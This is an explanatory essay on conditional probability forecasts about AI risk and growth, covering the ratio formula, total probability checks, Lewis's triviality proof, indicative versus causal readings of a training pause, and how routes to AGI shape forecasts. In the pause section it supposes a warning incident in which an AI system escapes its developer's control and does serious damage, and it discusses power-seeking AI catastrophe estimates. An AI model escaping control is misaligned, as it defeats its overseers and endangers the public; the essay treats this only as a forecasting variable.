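# Conditional probability forecasts about AI and the base distributions they need

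## What a conditional forecast is and what it is computed from

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. An ordinary forecast might give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, while a conditional forecast might give a 90% chance of rain tomorrow if the wind turns west tonight. If C is the condition and Y is the outcome, the probability of Y given C is written P(Y|C). Conditional forecasts are common in the debate about artificial intelligence because its effects on growth, jobs, security and human survival depend on how capable the systems become, which nobody knows.

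Forecasting platforms, websites where users post probabilities for future events, carry several questions of this kind. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) has a separate line for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive, the first ending in 2024 and the last in 2099. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a system that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. will_aldred (2024) posted a more direct question on the same site, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, and the forecast stood at 2% in October 2025.

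Survey teams ask selected experts conditional questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked for forecasts of the American economy under each. Their respondents were economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Much of the team works at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects and studies expert forecasts.

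Risk modellers use conditional probabilities to build arguments. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a narrower condition, in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also produces significant results in an operational risk study. Under that condition, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

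A conditional forecast separates the question of whether highly capable AI will arrive from the question of what would follow if it did. An unconditional forecast of growth or of catastrophe combines both judgements in one number, so two people can disagree about the number without knowing which judgement divides them. Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's economic effects is mostly disagreement about AI itself. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variance in the economic survey's growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%. More than four-fifths came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them.

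Two economists who imagine different AI systems when they read "rapid" will appear to disagree about economics, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.3% is small partly because the median economist's growth forecasts for 2030 differ little between scenarios, from 2.0% in the slow one to 3.3% in the rapid one. Even wide disagreement about which scenario will happen therefore has little effect on the total (the middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%). Still, the survey could not have shown where economists disagree without asking conditional questions.

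FRI tried something similar with people on opposite sides of the argument about extinction. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The answer to one of the best dividing questions the project found that are due to resolve by 2030 would close about 1.2 points of that gap, so the two sides will mostly still disagree in 2030 whatever the answer is.

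### One hundred futures

A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. Carlsmith uses the word for the probabilities he assigns to his premises. A conditional forecast depends on more than one credence.

Suppose a forecaster considers 100 ways the century might go and judges them equally likely. In 40 of them AGI arrives by 2040, and 6 of those 40 contain a catastrophe. Of the 60 futures without AGI by 2040, 2 contain a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative.

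| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| No AGI by 2040 | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The four inner cells, read as percentages, form a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of condition and outcome. The forecaster's base distribution, or base for short, is the full list of futures with their weights, and the table is one way of totaling those weights. The base contains far more detail than the table, such as who builds the AGI, in which year, and under what laws.

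To find the probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2040, discard the 60 futures in which the condition fails and see what share of the remaining 40 contain a catastrophe. The ratio formula puts this in symbols:

P(Y|C) = P(Y and C) / P(C)

Here that is 0.06 / 0.40, or 15%. The same step on the lower row gives P(Y|not C) = 0.02 / 0.60, about 3.3%. The unconditional probability, P(Y), is 8%. (The formula gives no answer when P(C) is zero, since it would then require division by zero.)

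The 6% is the probability that AGI arrives by 2040 and a catastrophe happens, while the 15% is the probability of a catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022, is also a joint probability, because it requires all six of his premises to come true, including the first, that the relevant AI systems become feasible by 2070. His probability of catastrophe given that they become feasible must be higher than his overall estimate, unless he is certain of that first premise.

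The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Because that year is conditional, shortening the result to "experts expect AGI by 2050" is a mistake. The overall probability of such agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so this happens somewhere in the later 2050s. The calculation is rough because it treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.

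### The total probability check

Every future with a catastrophe in it lies either in the upper row of the table or in the lower one, and never in both. So

P(Y) = P(Y and C) + P(Y and not C).

Multiplying both sides of the ratio formula by P(C) gives P(Y and C) = P(Y|C)P(C), and the lower row works the same way. Put these into the sum:

P(Y) = P(Y|C)P(C) + P(Y|not C)P(not C)

In the example, 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.033 × 0.60 = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, as in the table. This equation is the total probability check. It makes the unconditional forecast a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so P(Y) must lie between them. Any three of the four numbers P(Y), P(C), P(Y|C) and P(Y|not C) also usually determine the fourth. A forecaster who gives 40% for AGI by 2040, 15% for catastrophe given AGI, and 5% for catastrophe overall has contradicted herself, because the probability of AGI and catastrophe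 together is already 6%.

Failing the check proves that at least one number has to change, but not which one. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who starts with a 10% probability for some ultimate outcome. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome would be if that event happened and if it did not. The weighted average of the two conditional probabilities is 13%. Molly takes the shift as a sign that the exercise has clarified the expert's view, which is plausible if the 10% was a quick guess. An expert who had thought hard about the 10% might instead doubt the conditional probabilities.

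The same averaging applies to quantities, provided the forecasts are expected values. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave average probabilities of 38.6% to slow AI progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Their median annual growth forecasts for 2030 under the three scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is just under 2.5%, and their median unconditional forecast was 2.5%. This match is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because it combines average probabilities with median growth rates, and a group's forecasts can be consistent even when some members' forecasts are not. But the calculation does explain why economists expect large advances in AI and nearly ordinary growth. They give the scenario with the fastest growth only a 14% probability, and even in that scenario they forecast growth less than a percentage point above their unconditional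 forecast.

The check requires knowing whether a baseline figure is P(Y) or P(Y|not C). In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert among 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% given certain capabilities of large language models. If a single forecaster gave both figures and meant the 0.3% as her all-things-considered P(Y), her probability for the capabilities, P(C), could be at most 20%, because 0.015 × 0.20 = 0.003. If by "baseline" she meant the risk without those capabilities, P(Y|not C), the figures would put no limit on P(C).

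### Same question, different base

If four of the catastrophes move from the upper row of the table to the lower one, AGI still arrives by 2040 in 40 futures and a catastrophe still occurs in 8, but only 2 futures contain both. A forecaster might hold this base distribution if she thought war and engineered disease were the main dangers and expected AGI to help against both. Her P(Y|C) would be 2/40, or 5%, and her P(Y|not C) would be 6/60, or 10%.

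Both forecasters answer the same question, and both give AGI by 2040 a probability of 40% and catastrophe a probability of 8%. But the first thinks early AGI makes a catastrophe more likely, and the second thinks it makes one less likely. They therefore distribute the 8% differently over the rows, and their conditional forecasts differ by a factor of three. That distribution can't be worked out from the two totals alone.

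A third forecaster may have only the totals. She gives AGI a 40% probability and catastrophe an overall probability of 8%, but has never considered how the two are related. Her 8 catastrophes could all lie outside the AGI futures or all lie among them, so any forecast of catastrophe given AGI from 0% to 20% is consistent with her estimates.

A conditional forecast is determinate when the question and the forecaster's base distribution together fix one number. The first two forecasters have determinate answers, 15% and 5%. The third does not, but if someone presses her for a figure, she will give one that looks just like theirs.

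The gap may also lie in the question. Carlsmith warns that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. One person can still get a definite answer by keeping to her own interpretation, but a table comparing ten people's answers may be comparing answers about ten different conditions. LEAP's question about AGI leaves less room for interpretation because it specifies a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of LEAP's own panel decides whether such a system exists.

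An uncertain forecast can still be fixed, though it is easy to confuse being uncertain with not being fixed. The first forecaster's 15% expresses uncertainty about whether a future with early AGI would bring a catastrophe, but she has no doubt about the 15% itself. A wide distribution can also be fixed. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist put the 10th percentile for annual growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress at 1.0% and the 90th at 7.0%.

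A forecaster can be wrong because she miscounts, announcing 30% when her own futures give 15%. She can also be wrong because her base distribution fits the world badly. In that case, over many conditions that come true, outcomes to which she gives 15% will happen much more or much less often than that. Both mistakes presuppose that her beliefs determine a number. The third forecaster's beliefs don't, so if she says 15%, she hasn't miscounted, and 5% would have expressed her beliefs equally well. News about AI might lead her to change her 40% or her 8% and still leave the conditional probability undetermined. She needs a view on how likely catastrophes and early AGI are to occur together, and if the question is badly worded, she needs a better one.

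Anyone who writes, answers or judges a conditional question about AI therefore has several decisions to make before trusting the number, and each depends on the one before. The first is whether "if" means that the forecaster learns the condition is true or that an outside intervention makes it true. The second is how to specify the condition, given the different ways it could come true and whether its probability is large enough to divide by. The third is whether forecasters have a base distribution for it. If they do, it is worth asking them, scoring their answers, and combining the answers of several people or several steps.

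## Deciding what "if" means in the question

In 1970 the philosopher Ernest Adams compared two sentences about President Kennedy's death that differ only in their verbs. Anyone who knows Kennedy was murdered can accept "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did", since somebody must have killed him. "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful, and only someone who believes a second assassin was waiting nearby has much reason to accept it.

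We judge the sentence with "did" by imagining that we discover Oswald was innocent. The president is still dead, so the discovery changes only our belief about who killed him. We judge the sentence with "had" by imagining the moment before the shots, removing Oswald's act, and letting events run on from there. A forecasting question can be read in the same two ways. On the indicative reading, the forecaster supposes she has learned that the condition is true and considers everything its truth would reveal. On the causal reading, she supposes that something from outside brings the condition about, while its usual causes stay as they were.

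English verb forms separate the two readings well enough in the Oswald example, but poorly in questions about the future. "If Congress imposes a pause on AI training in 2028, how likely is a catastrophe by 2040?" could be about what a pause would indicate or what it would cause. Changing "imposes" to "were to impose" may not help. Krzyżanowska (2018), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, discusses the philosopher Keith DeRose's view that people can properly assert "if I were to do this, that would happen" in exactly the same circumstances as "if I do this, that will happen".

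Philosophers also disagree about whether "if" has one meaning here or two. Allan Gibbard thought the similarity between the two constructions "hides a profound semantic difference". Edgington (2008) quotes this remark in *Counterfactuals* but defends a single account of both. Forecasters don't need to settle this, because the two readings can give different probabilities whichever side is right.

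### The condition as a supposition

Frank Ramsey described the indicative procedure, which philosophers call the Ramsey test, in 1929. Ramsey thought that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither is sure of p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge", arguing about q on that basis, and so fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. The forecaster with 100 equally likely futures performs this test when she supposes that AGI arrives by 2040, and her answer is P(Y|C), or 15%.

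Adams turned the procedure into a thesis about when to assert a conditional. *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis 1986) states the thesis as follows: the assertability of "if C, Y" depends on P(Y|C), much as the assertability of a plain statement depends on the probability that it is true. The forecaster, whose P(Y|C) is 15%, should therefore be as reluctant to assert "if AGI arrives by 2040, there will be a catastrophe" as she would be to assert any plain statement she considers 15% likely.

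Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, went further. He took the conditional to be a proposition in its own right, something with a truth value in each possible state of the world, and required its probability to equal P(Y|C). In his example, the probability of the proposition that Johnson will win if Nixon is nominated should equal the probability that Johnson will win, on the condition of Nixon's nomination. (Some philosophers use "Adams's thesis" for this stronger claim too.)

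Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, disproved Stalnaker's claim by showing that, except in trivial cases, no statement with a fixed meaning has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. The claim would have suited forecasters well, because a conditional forecast would then be an ordinary forecast about a slightly unusual statement, which would be true in some futures and false in the rest.

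### Lewis's proof

Let C → Y stand for the supposed proposition "if C, Y". We assume that P(C → Y) = P(Y|C) holds for every reasonable set of beliefs, including those a forecaster would have after learning something new. We consider a forecaster who gives nonzero probability to each of "C and Y" and "C and not Y".

1. P(C → Y) = P(C → Y | Y)P(Y) + P(C → Y | not Y)P(not Y). This is the total probability equation, with C → Y in the place of the outcome.
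2. P(C → Y | Y) = P(Y | C and Y) = 1. The left side is the probability she would give the conditional after learning Y. By assumption it equals her new probability of Y given C, and she is by then certain of Y.
3. P(C → Y | not Y) = P(Y | C and not Y) = 0, by the same reasoning after she learns that Y is false.
4. Putting lines 2 and 3 into line 1 gives P(C → Y) = 1 × P(Y) + 0 × P(not Y) = P(Y).
5. But by assumption P(C → Y) = P(Y|C). So P(Y|C) = P(Y).

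Line 5 would mean that no condition ever changes the probability of an outcome. The forecaster's estimates contradict this, because she gives catastrophe a probability of 8% overall and 15% given early AGI.

Of the 100 futures, "If AGI arrives by 2040, there will be a catastrophe" is true in the 6 with both early AGI and a catastrophe, and false in the 34 with early AGI and no catastrophe. For its probability to be 15%, it must also be true in 9 of the 60 futures without early AGI. Suppose she learns that there will be no catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe given AGI drops to zero, so the conditional has to be false in every future she still considers possible, including the 58 with neither AGI nor catastrophe. That leaves only 2 futures without early AGI in which it could be true, 7 fewer than she needs. Counting those 2, the conditional is true in 8 of the 100 futures, so its probability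 is 8%, the same as the probability of a catastrophe, rather than 15%.

The proof assumes that C → Y obeys the ordinary laws of probability, as in line 1, and keeps the same meaning when the forecaster's beliefs change. It also assumes that the equality holds for her new beliefs as well as her old ones, and that she learns by conditioning, which means discarding the futures that the evidence rules out and keeping the relative weights of the others.

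In 1986 Lewis answered two objections to his use of learning. The first was that the denial of a very specific piece of evidence is too vague to be anyone's evidence, so a reasonable person might be able to learn Y but never "not Y". He therefore proved the result again for someone who could learn only one of a finite list of specific, mutually exclusive propositions. The second objection was that careful people never become completely certain of their evidence, so he gave another proof in which the evidence raises a proposition's probability but not all the way to 1.

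### Two speakers who are both right

Adams denied that an indicative conditional is a proposition, and Dorothy Edgington long defended the same position. On this view, a person who accepts "if C, Y" has a high P(Y|C) and is not describing any further fact. Line 1 then fails, because C → Y cannot be true in some futures and false in others. According to Kaufmann, Over and Sharma (2023), in *Conditionals*, Edgington now argues that conditionals do express propositions, but that the facts may leave their truth value undetermined when the condition is false.

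The other main response to the proof still treats the conditional as a proposition, but lets its content depend on what the speaker believes. On this view, the forecaster has learned Y by line 2, so the conditional there is a different proposition from the one in line 1, and the proof fails. Lewis accepted that his arguments do not apply to this view.

Gibbard's 1981 poker case is a reason to take one of these ways out. Sly Pete and Mr Stone are playing on a Mississippi riverboat, and Pete must call or fold. Zack has seen Stone's hand, which is good, and has signalled its contents to Pete. He concludes "if Pete calls, he will win", because Pete, knowing Stone's cards, would call only with a winning hand. Jack has seen both hands, knows that Pete's is weaker, and concludes "if Pete calls, he will lose". Neither has made a mistake or relied on a false belief about the game.

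Von Fintel (1998), in *Indicative Conditionals*, prefers Edgington's version of the example to Gibbard's. A gang boss has three hit men, Tom, Dick and Harry, and orders one of them to kill. A spy at one peephole sees Tom leave before the order, so he thinks that if the boss didn't tell Harry, he told Dick. A spy at another peephole sees Dick leave and thinks that if the boss didn't tell Harry, he told Tom. If the conditionals mean the same for everyone, they can't both be true. But neither spy has made an error, so they can't both be false, and there is no reason to call one true rather than the other. Edgington concluded that they shouldn't be assessed as true or false. Von Fintel prefers to say that their meaning depends on context, so that each spy says something true about the possibilities his own evidence leaves open.

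If the spies pool their evidence, they find out that the boss told Harry, and neither conditional is useful any more. Zack and Jack, by pooling theirs, would likewise find out that Pete is going to fold. So when two well-informed forecasters give opposite answers to a conditional question, it is worth asking what each knows before averaging their answers, because their combined evidence may show that the condition is unlikely to come true.

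Von Fintel also has a grammatical reply to the triviality results. He argues that in "the probability that Y if C", the if-clause restricts the futures over which "probability" ranges, and the phrase contains no complete conditional that could have a probability. He compares "a child in Emma's class is blonde", which is true if there is at least one blonde child, with "the probability that a child in Emma's class is blonde", which depends on the share of blonde children. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* argues that this does not escape the problem, because Lewis's reasoning threatens the restriction account as much as any other. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects instead that Lewis's proof held a rule of rational belief to too strict a standard, one that Lewis himself later gave up in other contexts.

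This dispute is still open, but forecasters can act on what the two main solutions have in common. Under both, there is no single claim, true or false in every future, whose probability all the forecasters are estimating. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2040, nobody can check whether "if AGI arrives by 2040, there will be a catastrophe" was true and score the 15% against the answer. Stalnaker explained the number through a conditional bet, which is won or lost if the condition holds and called off if it fails. The forecast is a fair price for that bet, and conditional prediction markets work on the same principle.

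### How people judge "if" sentences

A survey that asks "how probable is it that if C, Y?" depends on its respondents applying the Ramsey test, which gives 15% in the 100 futures. Some respondents might instead estimate the probability of "C and Y", which is 6%. Others might estimate the probability of "either C is false or Y is true", which logicians call the material conditional. That probability is 66%, because the material conditional is true in all 60 futures without early AGI as well as the 6 in which C and Y are both true. Differences this large are enough to make the survey's results unusable.

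According to Kaufmann and colleagues, most psychologists assumed until about 2000 that the material conditional was the correct interpretation of "if". They date the change to experiments that Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 2003, and describe growing evidence since then that people judge the probability of "if C, Y" by P(Y|C).

An experimenter can separate the interpretations by giving people a case where each one leads to a different answer. Niki Pfeifer's chapter in the same volume uses a die with two sides covered. The four visible sides show two black circles, one white circle and one black triangle, and people judge the conditional "if circle, then white". Suppose each covered side shows either a circle or a triangle, in black or white. Someone who uses the conditional probability should then answer between 1 in 5 and 3 in 5, the possible range for the share of circles that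 are white. Someone who hears "circle and white" should answer between 1 in 6 and 3 in 6, and someone who hears the material conditional should answer between 2 in 6 and 4 in 6. Twenty people worked through 20 tasks, and Pfeifer sorted their answers by interpretation. Because the sample is so small, the design is more useful to a survey writer than the exact share of answers that fit each interpretation.

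Results are less clear when experimenters ask whether a conditional is true instead of how probable it is. In several studies, many participants called a conditional with a false condition "irrelevant", which fits the idea that a conditional is like a bet that is called off if its condition is false. But a 2010 meta-analysis by Walter Schroyens found that this was a minority response. It was the most common response only when the condition and outcome were both false, and then only in tasks with a particular kind of negation.

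Across three experiments in *Possible Worlds Truth Table Task*, Skovgaard-Olsen, Collins and Klauer found that the overall pattern of participants' judgments best fitted the possible-worlds theory of Stalnaker and Lewis, and fitted neither the called-off bet nor the material conditional. On this theory, a conditional with a false condition is true if the outcome holds in the most similar situation where the condition is true. Participants saw pairs of photographs, such as a kitchen and a railway station, and later evaluated a conditional about one photograph from a pair. When the condition was false of that photograph, they could still remember the other one. In the third experiment, people who answered as the theory predicts formed the largest group. However, the design gave participants one obvious alternative to consult, whereas a question about early AGI has a great many, and respondents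 may not agree on which is most similar to the actual future.

Krzyżanowska raises a different doubt, which is that people usually expect the two halves of a conditional to be connected. "If Daniel Kahneman won a Nobel Prize, London is the capital of the United Kingdom" sounds absurd, though its conditional probability is close to 1. Suppose a spiritual teacher warns that Tom will never levitate unless he practises headstands every day. A listener who is certain that Tom will never levitate has to give the warning a conditional probability of 1, but will still want to call it nonsense. Someone asked how far she agrees with "if AI progress is rapid, growth will stay below 10%" may therefore give it a lower rating because rapid progress is no reason for low growth, even though she expects growth below 10% in any case.

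Asking for the probability of the outcome under a supposition is safer than asking for the probability that an "if" sentence is true. The wording "Suppose AGI arrives by 2040. What is the probability of a catastrophe by 2100?" makes the 6% answer unlikely and rules out the 66% answer. It still doesn't specify whether the respondent should suppose that she learns of AGI's arrival or that someone makes it arrive.

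### A pause that looks dangerous and helps

Suppose the condition is a year-long pause in training the most capable AI models, and the outcome is a catastrophe some time later. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a warning incident first, perhaps an AI system that escapes its developer's control and does serious damage. She puts the chance of a pause at 50% after a warning and 5% without one. A warning is also a sign that the systems are dangerous, so after one she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with a pause and 30% without. If there is no warning, she puts it at 4% with a pause and 6% without. These illustrative numbers give the following counts over 10,000 equally likely futures.

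| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, pause | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Warning, no pause | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| No warning, pause | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| No warning, no pause | 7,600 | 456 | 6% |

The indicative answer uses only the 1,400 futures with a pause. Of these, 216 (15.4%) contain a catastrophe, compared with 756 (8.8%) of the 8,600 futures without a pause, so news of a pause should make the forecaster more worried.

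To get the causal answer, we impose a pause on all 10,000 futures. The 2,000 with a warning then have a 20% risk, which makes 400 catastrophes, and the 8,000 without a warning have a 4% risk, which makes 320. The total is 720, or 7.2%. If we instead block a pause in every future, the total is 600 plus 480, or 10.8%, so a pause lowers the risk by a third.

The order reverses although both answers use the same risks. Only the weights differ. With W for the warning,

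indicative: P(Y|pause) = 0.20 × P(W|pause) + 0.04 × P(not W|pause) = 0.20 × 0.714 + 0.04 × 0.286 = 0.154

causal: P(Y|do(pause)) = 0.20 × P(W) + 0.04 × P(not W) = 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.072

The "do" marks an intervention. Unlike conditioning on a pause, imposing one doesn't change the forecaster's beliefs about what came before it. Learning that there is a pause raises the probability of a warning from 20% to 71%, because most pauses follow warnings. Imposing a pause leaves the probability at 20%, because the warning either has or hasn't happened by then. Kaufmann and colleagues associate the formal tools for interventions mainly with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

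The causal calculation is correct only if the warning is the only thing that affects both the pause and the risk. If cautious governments both pause more readily and supervise laboratories better, the forecaster also has to weight the futures by type of government. The 2026 survey of economists included a question about growth under rapid AI progress, and the same problem arises there if whatever speeds up AI also raises growth in other ways.

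The total probability check applies only to the indicative pair. The forecaster's overall risk is 972 catastrophes in 10,000 futures, or 9.7%, and her probability of a pause is 14%. Weighting the indicative pair, 15.4% and 8.8%, by 14% and 86% gives 9.7%. Applying the same weights to the causal pair, 7.2% and 10.8%, gives 10.3%. She would need a 30% probability of a pause to get 9.7% from the causal pair. So a forecaster who fails the check may have reasoned well about causes, and an organiser who adjusts her numbers until they pass will destroy the information that a policymaker wanted.

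### Which reading a decision needs

The indicative reading suits anyone who will learn whether the condition holds but doesn't control it. An insurer who hears of a pause should raise his estimate of the risk to 15.4%, and so should a forecaster planning her response to the news. A legislator deciding whether to impose a pause needs the causal answer. If she compares 15.4% with 8.8%, she will vote against a measure that cuts the risk by a third whether or not there has been a warning.

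Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theorists judge it by the conditional probabilities of the outcomes given the act. James Joyce, who defends the causal theory, complains that the evidential theory puts "the pursuit of good news ahead of the pursuit of good results". Many causal theorists conclude that a person making a decision should avoid indicative conditionals and think about what would happen if she were to act.

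DeRose thinks this goes too far. People constantly use sentences like "if we take a cab, we won't be late" to make decisions, and nothing goes wrong. In his view, all the conditionals people use in deciding are indicatives, but some indicatives are useless for deciding because of the speaker's grounds for accepting them. Zack reasons backwards from Pete's call to the good hand that must have led to it, so his "if Pete calls, he will win" would be terrible advice for Pete. Jack reasons forwards from the cards to the result, so Pete should listen to him. The 15.4% is like Zack's conditional, because the forecaster reaches it by reasoning backwards from the pause to a probable warning.

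Krzyżanowska agrees that indicatives can guide decisions but objects to DeRose's test for the bad ones. She argues that reasoning backwards doesn't always spoil advice, and that some useless conditionals don't involve it. "If Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law" works back from the job to the degree, and it may be good advice. In her other example, Felicity sees Felix in an outlandish purple jacket and says that if he wears that, he will be able to wear anything. A timid Felix shouldn't take this as a way to gain confidence, yet on Krzyżanowska's account Felicity has not reasoned back to an earlier cause. The jacket example is the weaker of the two, because confidence surely helps to explain why a person wears such a jacket. Krzyżanowska looks instead at the kind of inference that links condition and outcome. Zack, for example, infers the win from the call by asking what would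 best explain the call.

Her account and DeRose's imply the same answer about the pause, where the most likely explanation is a warning. Both also require knowing how the speaker got from the condition to the outcome. Pete could work that out if he knew what Zack had seen, but a legislator with a table of forecasts can't, because 15.4% looks the same whether the forecaster thinks that pauses cause catastrophes or that governments pause when they are frightened. DeRose may well be right about conversation, but a forecast without its reasons is a poor guide to action unless the question specified the causal reading.

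### Wordings

Changing the verb is an unreliable way to specify what "if" means. *Indicatives, Subjunctives, and the Falsity of the Antecedent* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins, 2021) cites an experiment by Valerie Thompson and Ruth Byrne that asked people what a speaker meant to imply. About 48% took a "had … would have" conditional to imply that its condition was false, compared with 2% for an indicative. If a question uses the "had … would have" form for a pause that is still possible, respondents could think the organisers have ruled it out. It is better to describe how the condition comes about.

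For the indicative reading, the question might be: "Suppose you learn in January 2029 that the United States paused the training of frontier AI models throughout 2028. You learn nothing else. How likely do you now think it is that a catastrophe will happen by 2040?" The date makes it clear that the respondent is receiving news, and "nothing else" leaves her to infer why the pause happened.

To get the causal reading, a question could say, "Suppose that a lottery in January 2028, unconnected with anything that has happened in AI, decides that the United States will pause the training of frontier AI models throughout that year. Events before the draw have gone as you expect. How likely is a catastrophe by 2040?" The lottery makes the pause independent of its usual causes. If a real lottery made the decision, the indicative and causal answers would be the same. But nobody expects one, so the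 forecast will probably never be tested, and some respondents will be distracted by wondering what kind of government would decide this by lottery. Telling respondents to hold everything else equal avoids that distraction, but the future it describes is no more likely to happen.

The organiser can also put the warning into the condition and ask four indicative questions, one for each row of the table, along with the probability of a warning. Given a warning, the forecast risk is 20% with a pause and 30% without one on either reading, provided nothing else influences both the pause and the risk. The organiser can then calculate the 7.2% and the 10.8% from the answers, and she can check the forecast for whichever of the four conditions comes true. This method takes five questions instead of two, and it corrects only for the common causes she thought to include.

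## How the answer depends on the ways the condition could come true

The 15.4% risk of catastrophe given a pause is an average of two very different risks: 20% if a warning incident came before the pause, and 4% if none did. Any conditional forecast breaks down in the same way. List the routes, meaning the distinct ways in which the condition could come true, so that every future in which C holds belongs to exactly one of them. Then

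P(Y|C) = Σ P(Y|C, r) × P(r|C)

where the sum runs over the routes r. P(Y|C, r) is the probability of the outcome on a given route, and P(r|C) is that route's share of the futures in which the condition holds. This mixture formula follows from the ratio formula. P(Y and C) is the sum of P(Y and C and r) over the routes, and each of those terms equals P(Y|C, r) × P(r|C) × P(C), so dividing the sum by P(C) gives the result.

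### Two routes to AGI by 2035

Suppose AGI could arrive by 2035 either through a race between rival developers or through a gradual, regulated build-up. Two experts, Ruth and Greg, agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 30% after a race and 5% after a gradual build-up. Ruth thinks that if AGI arrives by 2035, there is an 80% chance that a race produced it. Greg puts that chance at 20%.

Ruth: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.01 = 25%

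Greg: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 10%

Anyone who saw only the 25% and the 10% would probably conclude that Ruth thinks AGI is more dangerous than Greg does. In fact they disagree about how companies and governments will behave, and a debate between them about the technology would get nowhere. (Both answers are determinate. A forecaster with no settled split between the routes could defend any figure from 5% to 30%.)

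The 15-point gap is the 25-point difference between the two risks multiplied by the 0.6 difference between the two shares. If the routes were equally dangerous, the gap would be zero however much Ruth and Greg disagreed about the shares.

The weights in the formula are P(r|C), which is easy to confuse with P(r). Suppose 40 of Ruth's 100 futures contain a race and 60 contain a gradual build-up. Races are fast, so 24 of the 40 produce AGI by 2035, but only 6 of the 60 gradual futures do. The condition holds in 30 futures, and 24 of those contain a race, so a race gets 80% of the weight even though Ruth gives it only a 40% chance overall.

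Her answer also changes with the deadline. If 36 of the race futures and 36 of the gradual ones produce AGI by 2050, the race's share drops to half and her forecast drops from 25% to 17.5%. Her forecast drops because the later deadline includes more of the gradual, careful futures, not because she thinks either route has become safer.

### Naming the route or the date

An organiser can find out what Ruth and Greg disagree about by asking three questions instead of one. How likely is a catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2035 through a race? How likely is it if AGI arrives by then through a gradual build-up? And if AGI arrives by 2035, how likely is it that a race produced it? Ruth and Greg both answer 30% to the first question and 5% to the second, and they disagree only on the third.

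Separating the routes means asking more questions, each with a less probable condition. If Greg gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 30%, he gives AGI by 2035 through a race only 6%. If the organiser also distinguishes private from state projects and asks about three separate periods, there are 12 conditions, and Greg will give some of them less than 1%. Few of these conditions will come true, so few of the forecasts can be compared with events. The organiser must also define the routes. If Ruth counts any competition as a race and Greg counts only competition in which firms skip safety tests, they are answering different questions again.

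Dates are easier to define than routes. Suppose Ruth and Greg both think that AGI before 2030 could come only from a race, and that AGI between 2030 and 2035 could come only from a gradual build-up. Then both will answer 30% for AGI in 2028 and 5% for AGI in 2033, so naming the year works as well as naming the route. It works less well if they disagree about how AGI would arrive in a given year.

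Metaculus forecasts for separate arrival periods show how much the date of AGI's arrival can matter. In November 2025, they put existential risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. Two people who accept all four figures can still give different answers when asked only about AGI arriving by 2099. If one expects it soon and gives the periods, in order, weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, her answer is 37%. If the other expects it later and gives them weights of 5%, 20%, 40% and 35%, his answer is 20%.

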